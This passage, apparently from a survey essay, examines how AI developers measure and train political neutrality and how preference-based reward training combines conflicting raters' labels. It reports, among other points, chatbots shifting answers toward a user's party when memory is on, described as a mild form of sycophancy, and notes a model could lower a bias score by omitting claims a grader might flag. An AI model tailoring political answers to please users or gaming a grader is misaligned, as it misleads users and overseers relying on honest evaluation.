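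These scores are now dated. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that figure. The site also ran its own test of 36 pairs, in which a judge from outside Anthropic passed two of the three models on 34 to 36 pairs. Those results are consistent with a 99% rate, but with only 36 pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

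### Faults in a single answer

OpenAI's test looks at one answer at a time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each response on five axes:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
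- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one viewpoint where several legitimate ones exist and the user didn't ask for one side.
- Political refusals: declining to engage without a valid reason.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly on emotionally charged prompts, and liberal ones affected the models more than conservative ones did. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

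OpenAI also wrote reference responses to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even these scored above zero. The rubric may penalise things that a good answer can't avoid, the grader may make mistakes, or the references may be slightly biased. A developer who trained a model towards a score of zero would be training it to score lower than OpenAI's own examples. The model could lower its score by becoming more neutral, or by leaving out any specific claim that the grader might flag.

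OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT were similar, fewer than about 0.17% of its political responses would show signs of bias, which is still low.

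Both companies' tests treat a request to argue one side differently from an open question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes this distinction explicit and sets a separate neutrality standard for each type of prompt. "Argue that assisted dying should be legal" is a directed prompt, "Should it be legal?" is a normative one, and a question with a false premise is a loaded one. The paper's flowchart ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality" because no fixed set of rules can remove the ambiguity in the concept of neutrality.

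### Training towards the midpoint

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built neutrality into the reward to address bias that is hard to see in any single answer. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and distinguished extremists from ordinary Muslims. Each answer might be defensible if read without the other.

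The researchers measured sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. Sentiment consistency is high when a model uses similar rhetoric about paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan. A judge checks for 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. Helpfulness consistency is high when the model gives substantive answers to both requests. The researchers trained for both because a model can do well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness consistency by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user asks.

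For the training prompts, the researchers began with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used a language model to keep roughly 500 with a clear left–right divide. Half of the 1,000 prompts are open, in the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. An AI judge, also Gemini, scored the response in training from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparison with these two anchors, and its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward is

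r(x, y) = r_bias(b) × r_aux(h)

where b is the slant score, h is the helpfulness score, and r_bias and r_aux convert these scores into points. The slant is worth 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 points for scores of 1 to 5, so it peaks at the "balanced" score of 3. Helpfulness is worth 0, 1 or 3 points. Multiplying them gives the following rewards.

| Slant of the response | Unhelpful | Fence-sitting | Substantive |
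|---|---|---|---|
| Far left or far right (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaning left or right (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

A substantive answer with a slight lean earns 6, more than a perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question. For "Tell me about assisted dying", answer A would earn 3 if the judge found it clearly slanted, answer B could earn 12 if it were well developed, and answer C would earn nothing.

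The other 500 prompts ask for one side, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "how bad". The judge scores these responses only for helpfulness, from 0 to 5, and the scores correspond to rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. If the prompt asks how good legalisation would be, A could receive a reward of 2, while B might lose points for hedging. The same training run can therefore reward A on one prompt and B on another. This makes sense if users are entitled to a one-sided case when they ask for it, but that is a value judgement not stated in the reward table.

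Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, as judged by GPT-5.5. The best results among the larger commercial models were 47.4% and 87.6%, both from Grok 4.1 Fast. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the trained model's sentiment consistency was lower, at 45.2%, but it still had the highest average of the two measures.

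The trained model scored 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, up from 82%, although the researchers had not trained it on the test's prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% in the same run. Anthropic's own figure was 95%, and the gap may be due to a different grader or different instructions. Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency was only 39.3% by Phan and colleagues' measure. The two tests grade different things on different scales, but a model that scores 95% for even-handedness can still use slanted wording.

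A high score also depends on the anchors. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one, their midpoint lies too far right, and training will treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and audited several models' anchors before choosing Gemini's, but they did not test anchors written by people.

Consistency between paired subjects is also hard to judge because the two may not deserve the same treatment. A fair account of two presidents might criticise one more than the other if he did more things that most people regard as wrong, but a judge looking for symmetry could penalise this as bias. Requests to argue each side of the assisted dying debate are easier to compare because they concern the same law, though one side may still have better evidence on a particular point.

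The training also changed the model's stated policy preferences, though the researchers had not targeted them. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest developers might prefer to aim for the conclusions of a representative citizens' assembly.

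*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a related method, which labels each training prompt with the editorial perspective of the target answer so that developers can later request "UNBIASED" answers. Its 3,240 new prompt pairs cover the same categories and task types as Anthropic's test, so success on that test would be weak evidence that the model is even-handed on unfamiliar requests.

### Neutrality outside the test

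All the tests so far use short exchanges with no history, but chatbots increasingly remember their users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a preliminary audit that Princeton researchers ran just before the US midterms. They had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, with memory on and off. Turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised.

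The shift is small, but any test that checks answers one at a time can miss it. A Democrat and a Republican can each receive an answer that a grader would pass, even though each answer leans slightly toward that user's side. This is a mild form of the sycophancy that comes from rewarding a model for each user's approval.

ChatGPT gave these users an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A week after the election, the researchers used 167 people's accounts to ask ChatGPT whom the account holder should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that 34 of 616 answers named a better match, usually a Democrat. The mostly Democratic list could reflect bias or an accurate reading of the candidates' positions on the priorities that the researchers chose. A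 paired test would also use priorities that Republican voters tend to have.

Refusing to recommend candidates can hide a model's political lean without removing it. In a study reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, a research studio asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the developer API; the consumer versions of both chatbots declined the same request. Because the prompt ruled out a neutral answer, the study can't show that either product is biased in ordinary use, but it does show that models with similar refusals can answer very differently when forced to choose.

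People asked outright whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in the October sample. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where they have less information from other sources and a small lean in the answer may matter more.

### Maximum equal approval

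In the tests above, an AI judge decides what looks biased. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave this to people who disagree about the issue. For two sides, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be their average approval of response y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is then

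y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over responses y on the Pareto frontier

It is the response on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval. Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval.

Suppose supporters of legalisation give response A an approval of 0.8 and opponents give it 0.4, while both sides give response B 0.6. If 70% of raters are supporters, A has the higher average approval (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, against 0.60). If the target is equal approval from both sides, B is preferred regardless of how many raters each side has.

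The frontier matters because equality alone is a poor goal. If both sides rated a refusal 0.3, the gap would be zero, but the 0.6 response would be better for everyone, so the refusal would not be on the frontier.

Other measures of imbalance include the ratio of the two scores and the lower of the two scores, which a developer would try to raise. If the frontier is continuous and includes responses that favour each side, all of these measures lead to the same point, where s₁ equals s₂. With only a few candidates, the rule can choose approvals of 0.51 and 0.51 over approvals of 0.90 and 0.50, lowering one side's approval by 0.39 to raise the other's by 0.01. Stray and colleagues expect that small changes in wording would produce responses in between, but a developer has to generate them.

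### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 US issues where values conflict, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They collected eight responses to each prompt. Five were the default answers of five models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for, one arguing against, and one that gave each side a short paragraph and acknowledged reasonable disagreement.

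They recruited 7,434 people in the US, who each stated a position on four issues and gave seven ratings to one response per issue. They released the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. Participants didn't know which model had written a response. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree".

| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
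|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced responses differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of a balanced response was, on average, less than 10% below their approval of one that argued their own side. Balanced responses reached maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. Approval of Grok's default responses was almost as even but lower on both sides, so they were on the frontier for only 5% of issues.

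The default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal overall, but this varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most default responses were more popular with the conservative side. Grok's default responses leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

Averages also hide the hardest cases. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when they saw a balanced response instead of one that agreed with them, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to participants' disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

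This is better evidence than an AI grader's score because the people judging each response held opposing views. But an average of 0.68 falls short of "agree", so "high approval" overstates it a little. Each response had about 19 raters, too few to identify the best response to a given prompt, and the researchers combined the ten prompts on each issue. Participants also read answers to other people's questions, not their own. Someone who asks an angry question and gets a short, orderly answer may be less pleased with it than an onlooker, and responses to charged prompts received lower ratings.

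The study measured existing responses and didn't train a model. To use maximum equal approval as a reward, a developer would need to predict each side's approval of new responses, and errors in those predictions could favour one side.

### Who counts as a side

Equal approval gives every group that counts as a side the same weight, however small the group is, and gives other groups no separate weight. Deciding whether a group counts as a side therefore matters more than it would in a plain average.

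Suppose a third group would allow assisted dying only for people with a terminal illness. Supporters and opponents both give one response 0.6, but the third group gives it 0.3 because it leaves out their position. All three groups give another response 0.5. The first response wins if only supporters and opponents are counted, but adding the third group makes the second response win, even though no one's ratings have changed.

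Stray and colleagues used two sides per issue but say that the definition extends to more. They suggest choosing the sides by proportionally representative clustering, which sorts people by their opinions. If a developer divides n people into k sides, this method guarantees representation to every group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. With four sides, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the population. Guaranteeing representation to a 5% minority, such as disabled people who share a particular worry about assisted dying, would take 20 sides, and no readable answer could cover 20 positions. The developer also has to choose k and decide how to measure similarity.

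Wikipedia's neutrality rule gives less space to positions that few people hold. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts the rule into a definition that requires an article to present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" without exaggerating fringe ones. Stray and colleagues' framework could also aim for approval in proportion to each side's size, rather than equal approval, but this would give minorities less protection.

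### Balance on matters of fact

A neutral response is misleading if it presents a false claim as one of two reasonable views. Suppose many opponents of assisted dying wrongly believe that a law has already removed a safeguard. A response that corrects them gets an approval score of 0.7 from supporters and 0.5 from opponents, while a vaguer response gets 0.6 from both. Maximum equal approval favours the vaguer response because both groups approve of it equally. The same would happen if supporters held the false belief.

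Stray and colleagues chose questions about policy, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also predict that equal approval will push models towards accuracy, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments. This could work for falsehoods that favour one side, since the other has a reason to notice them. It is less likely to work when correcting a false belief offends the people who hold it, or when both sides share the belief. Stray and colleagues leave testing the prediction to future research.

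A developer can reduce the problem by checking facts separately and looking for equal approval only among the accurate responses, but must still decide which questions are matters of fact. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and OpenAI penalises missing viewpoints only where they are "legitimate". Applying either standard requires someone to decide first which disputes are open.

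### American sides in other countries

Anthropic, OpenAI, and Phan and colleagues built their tests mainly around American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest its five axes apply in other regions, but the topics and the meaning of each side may differ there. Even within the US, a single left–right scale describes people's views poorly. In the PARETO data, positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide, and many people combined liberal and conservative positions. Defining sides separately for each issue avoids this problem.

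Training for political neutrality in countries with several large parties takes more than a new list of topics. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Researchers compared the stance of each text with the parties' positions. None of the models clearly favoured one party, and most of their texts fell near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

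The middle is also a political position. Voters on either side who think Sweden needs a sharp change of direction have no reason to regard a centrist text as neutral. A party near the centre may benefit even if no model favours it by name. Phan and colleagues say their method could work in multi-party systems with local topics, but a reward that peaks halfway between two anchors would have to change to place eight parties.

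### Neutrality as a value

If a chatbot presents assisted dying as a matter on which reasonable people differ, people who believe it is killing may object, and so may people who believe the current law forces people to die in agony. Both groups are objecting to the neutral stance itself, so a better-balanced answer won't satisfy them.

A related objection is that equal treatment favours whoever already has power. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argues that formal equality under oppression reproduces the status quo. They answer that equal approval gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has the power. The first answer holds only if the developer counts the less powerful group as a side. The other two are reasons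 to put peace between the sides ahead of taking the right side, and people who think an injustice is urgent may reject that priority.

Stray and colleagues defend neutrality by its purpose, which is to keep the trust of people who disagree. They don't claim that it is free of values, and they accept that some AI systems should be advocates. This is a better defence than an appeal to objectivity, because knowing what neutrality is for helps us judge when it might not be worth having. Neutrality matters more for a chatbot that serves a whole country than for one that a campaign group offers its members. Contractors to the US government may have less freedom to choose, since a 2025 order requires their models to be "ideologically neutral".

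The usual reply to these objections is that developers can approximate neutrality even if they can't achieve it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*, a 2025 position paper by Fisher and colleagues that Stray and colleagues cite, takes this view. The PARETO results support the practical part of the claim. On average, GPT's balanced responses had a much smaller gap in approval than its default ones (0.01 against 0.12), so a developer can make a model more neutral by this definition without knowing what perfect neutrality would be.

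Even approximate neutrality needs a definition, because different definitions can favour different responses. When a user asks for the case for legalising assisted dying, a one-sided essay can pass Anthropic's test, while a balanced response would probably come closer to equal approval. A developer who trains towards neutrality should publish its definition, its list of sides and its rule for disputed facts, then have people on each side rate the trained model's answers. On an issue like abortion, where some people disapprove of hearing the other side at all, the developer should report their ratings separately, because a good average over 20 issues would hide their objection.

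## How conflicting labels become one score

Maximum equal approval measures each side's approval separately, while ordinary reward training pools everyone's labels into one ranking. Social choice theory studies mathematically how voting rules combine many people's rankings into one, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to using one such rule.

### The voting rule in the formula

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of response y is its average win rate:

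Borda(y) = average over the other responses z of P(y preferred to z)

Here P(y preferred to z) is the share of raters who choose y over z.

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited labels, and so knows the shares exactly; that raters compare every pair of responses equally often; and that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives to other text. Halpern and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require equally frequent comparisons, in which each opponent z counts in proportion to how often the developer samples it.

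The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score lowers the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x, y) is zero. This gives

average over z of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is the actual win rate. The model therefore gets every response's average win rate right, though it can be wrong about particular pairs. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so a response with a higher actual win rate must also have a higher score. (The full proof counts a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, which doesn't affect the order.)

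Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 on the assumption that choices follow the formula. The later theorem also holds when they don't, as when raters have conflicting values. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that Direct Preference Optimization follows the Borda count too, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the voting rule.

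### How the choice of candidates picks the winner

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to the question about assisted dying. Answer A argues for legalisation, B is balanced, and C is a refusal. From best to worst, 55 raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

If the developer collects only comparisons of A and B, A wins 55 to 45 and its score is higher than B's by log(55/45), or 0.20. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the win rates are as follows.

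| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | **0.725** |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

B now gets the top score, although no rater has changed their mind and 55% still prefer A to B. With A's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The fitted model predicts that 63% of raters will choose B over A, but only 45% do. It also predicts that 82% will choose B over C, but everyone does. These errors cancel because the predicted and actual percentages both average 72.5%.

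Even a small share of refusals can have this effect. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely, B overtakes A once more than 10% of the draws are C. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They stress that more data won't solve the problem, since the order depends on the mix of responses even with infinitely many labels.

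The calculation uses only the rankings, so it would give the same result if C were a copy of B with a clumsy sentence added instead of a refusal. The 55 would still rank A over B over C, and the 45 would rank B over C over A. B would win because the developer had sampled the balanced answer twice. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular risk for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to catch. A proposed remedy reweights the comparisons so that adding a near-copy has little effect on the other scores.

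Storing only the majority label for each pair changes the rule again. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so A gets the highest reward, whereas B gets it if the developer keeps all 100 votes per pair. Training on majority labels did badly in the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, but that experiment doesn't show whether A or B is the fairer winner.

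Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. Suppose the 55 supporters of A pretend to prefer C, the refusal, to B, the balanced answer. B's average win rate falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport like this. A contractor who sees a few scattered comparisons could hardly do so, but an organised group voting on a public comparison site might.

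### How strongly people care

Preference labels also leave out how much a choice matters to the rater. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the supporters' satisfaction is 1 with A and 0 with C. The opponents' satisfaction is 0.5 with B, 0.4 with C and 0 with A. The supporters always rank B second, whether their satisfaction with it is close to 1 or close to 0.

| Supporters' satisfaction with B | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
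|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.55** | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | **0.72** | 0.18 |

If raters always choose the response they like more, both rows produce the same labels, and the Borda count puts B first in both. In the first row, B's average satisfaction is half of A's. A majority also prefers A to each of the others in that row, so the Borda count can disagree with the average even when every majority vote agrees with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method that outputs a single score can always recover the order of average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

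In one example, a developer trains a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions, using the users' comparisons of its answers. Most users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

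Each rater can affect a response's score only through where they rank it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals the average, over raters, of the response's percentile among the candidates. A student who badly needs to hear about the grant can move that answer from the bottom of their own list to the top, but no further. The same limit usefully prevents a small group with extreme demands from outweighing everyone else. The researchers accept both points and say that catering to the people with the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

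The loss of information does no harm in some cases. If raters' satisfaction varies around its average in the same random way for every response, the Borda order matches the order of average satisfaction. That assumption is plausible when people judge which of several summaries is clearest, but much less plausible for assisted dying, where A divides people more than B does.

### Distortion

How much satisfaction can a training method lose because it sees only comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a quantity from voting theory:

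distortion = (best achievable average satisfaction) / (average satisfaction the method achieves), in the worst case

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. In the first row of the table above, choosing B gives a ratio of 0.55/0.28, or about 2. The worst case covers every possible population of users.

Gölz and colleagues assume that people don't always choose the response they like more. A person chooses y over z with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and k measures how reliably people choose what they like more. At k = 5, someone who is fully satisfied with one response and not at all with the other picks the first 99.3% of the time. People choose less consistently when the difference in satisfaction is small, and this helps the developer because vote shares then carry some information about how much people care.

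That information is incomplete. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

in some population. At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method would achieve only about 40% of the possible average there. The table gives the bounds for large k, with and without a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point.

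| Method | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization | Between about k and a constant times k² | At least exponential in k |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Lower bound for any method | About k/2 | About k/2 |

With a limit, the standard methods have no bound for a given k if the developer picks the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

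Nash learning from human feedback doesn't give each response a single score. It treats training as a game between two models, in which a model wins when raters prefer its response to the other's, and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time. It reaches the lower bound regardless of the population or how the developer samples the pairs.

For the 100 raters, Nash learning without a limit always gives A, because 55% prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C. Unlike the Borda winner, this result doesn't change when the developer adds C. But the 45 opponents get their last choice every time. If the supporters would have been almost as satisfied with B, as in the second row of the earlier table, Nash learning achieves an average of 0.55 when 0.72 was possible. A method with a better worst-case guarantee can therefore still do worse for some populations, and the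 average doesn't show who bears the loss.

The bounds also assume that the goal is average satisfaction. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never give a large minority its last choice would reject that goal, so low distortion would not reassure them.

### Which combinations make sense

A developer might prefer to decide openly how to combine different groups' rewards, such as by averaging them or by raising the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues asked which combinations give a definite answer from comparison data. They modelled several types of user, each with its own reward function and each making choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

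Because the formula depends only on differences between rewards, adding 3 to all of the opponents' rewards does not change their predicted choices. Suppose supporters' rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, and opponents' rewards are 0 for A and 1.5 for B. A rule that maximizes the lowest reward picks B, because its lowest reward is 1 and A's is 0. After adding 3 to the opponents' rewards, the lowest rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. B's average reward is 0.25 higher than A's in both cases.

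Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) always gives the same order. This rules out the worst-off rule and Nash social welfare, which multiplies the rewards together. They recommend weighting every person equally, since other weights need a strong justification.

The result applies only to comparison data. Maximum equal approval is not a weighted sum, but it uses approval ratings on a scale with a fixed meaning, which comparisons don't provide. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to ask raters how acceptable each response is and assume that a rating of 0.6 means much the same to different people.

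Even the average assumes that people who choose more consistently care more about the outcome. In this model, a type has large differences in reward if its members choose consistently, so a careful rater who never wavers counts for more in the average than one who is tired or torn. But consistency may be a poor measure of how much someone has at stake.

Standard training doesn't find the raters' average preference. Suppose half the raters prefer A by 4 points and the other half prefer B by 2, so A's average lead is 1. The formula gives the first half a 98% chance of choosing A and the second half a 12% chance, so about 55% of labels favour A. A single model fitted to those labels puts A ahead by only 0.20, a fifth of the true average. A developer can't correct this from anonymous labels alone.

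Knowing more about the raters helps. If each label comes with a second one from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can approximately correct the training objective of Direct Preference Optimization. If every type of rater labels every comparison, a version of the objective converges on the best model given enough data, but it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no objective of this direct kind can also use the disputed comparisons, which take the most effort to understand, and still converge on the best model. Doing both requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

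### Is favouring compromise a fault?

B's victory in the three-way vote might seem a good outcome, because nobody ranks B last and many people would want a chatbot to give a balanced answer about assisted dying. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. They also report the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

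Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary. One type strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they have the highest Borda count because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion".

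They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four answers, which ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as candidates and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer won the Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent also changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and inferred the rewards from a model of choice, so the example shows that real opinions can produce the effect but not how often they do.

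But the Borda count doesn't reliably favour compromise. Suppose the developer replaces the refusal with D, a response that argues against legalisation. The 55 supporters rank A over B over D, and the 45 opponents rank D over B over A. The average win rates are then 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for D, so the majority's first choice beats the balanced answer, B, which everyone ranks second.

If the developer adds the refusal back and both groups rank it just below B, B's average rises to 0.67 and it wins again, because it is now also compared with something everyone likes less. That makes the compromise hard to defend to the 55 people who prefer A, since A would have won with a different set of candidates. A developer who wants compromise would do better to make it the stated goal, as maximum equal approval does, and argue for it.

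### When everyone is overruled

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

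The Borda count satisfies the first but not the second. In the running example, the ranking A over B over C agrees with the majority on every pair, yet B gets the top score.

Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate both axioms, even the first. A linear reward model is a restricted model that describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. In their theory, each rater also has a set of weights.

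For example, suppose responses vary in two features, how forcefully they take a side and how much evidence they give. Two-thirds of raters like forcefulness (weight 1) and like evidence more (weight 3). The other third dislike forcefulness (weight −1) and are indifferent to evidence (weight 0).

| Response | Forcefulness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.01 |

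Every rater prefers R′ to R because R′ is slightly less forceful and gives slightly more evidence. If raters compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for forcefulness and 0.21 for evidence. With these weights, R scores 0 and R′ scores about −0.001, so R ranks above the response that every rater prefers.

The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs differ far more in their features, so they largely determine the weights. The unanimous pair differs so little that ranking it wrong barely raises the loss. A model that could set all four scores freely would rank R′ above R, because everyone prefers R′ to R and this would raise R′'s win rate.

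The violation in this example is tiny and involves two nearly identical responses. Violations between responses with similar features can still be serious, because features can miss differences that matter to readers. For example, "assisted dying is legal here" and "assisted dying is illegal here" might have similar features, but everyone who knows the law would prefer the true one.

Using only the majority's choice for each pair restores the second axiom but not the first. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule of this kind can overrule a unanimous preference, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one.

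Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It starts with the response that wins the most majority votes and checks whether any set of weights could rank it first without violating a unanimous preference. If none could, it tries the response with the next most wins. It then fills each lower place in the same way. They present the rule as a theoretical result and did not set out to outperform existing methods.

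### What the 2026 papers add

Making a reward model moderately more flexible doesn't guarantee that it will respect a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on the size of their parameters. Larger models require larger counterexamples. A polynomial of degree 3 needs 14 responses, and the number needed for networks grows roughly with the cube of the width. No fixed size is therefore safe for every dataset, but a large model won't necessarily fail on a given one.

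They also found that fitting a linear reward respects unanimous preferences, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in all directions of the feature space equally often. In the example above, this would mean including more pairs that differ as R and R′ do, with larger differences. Even then, the reward can contradict majority preferences. No real dataset meets these conditions exactly, but developers can choose which responses to compare.

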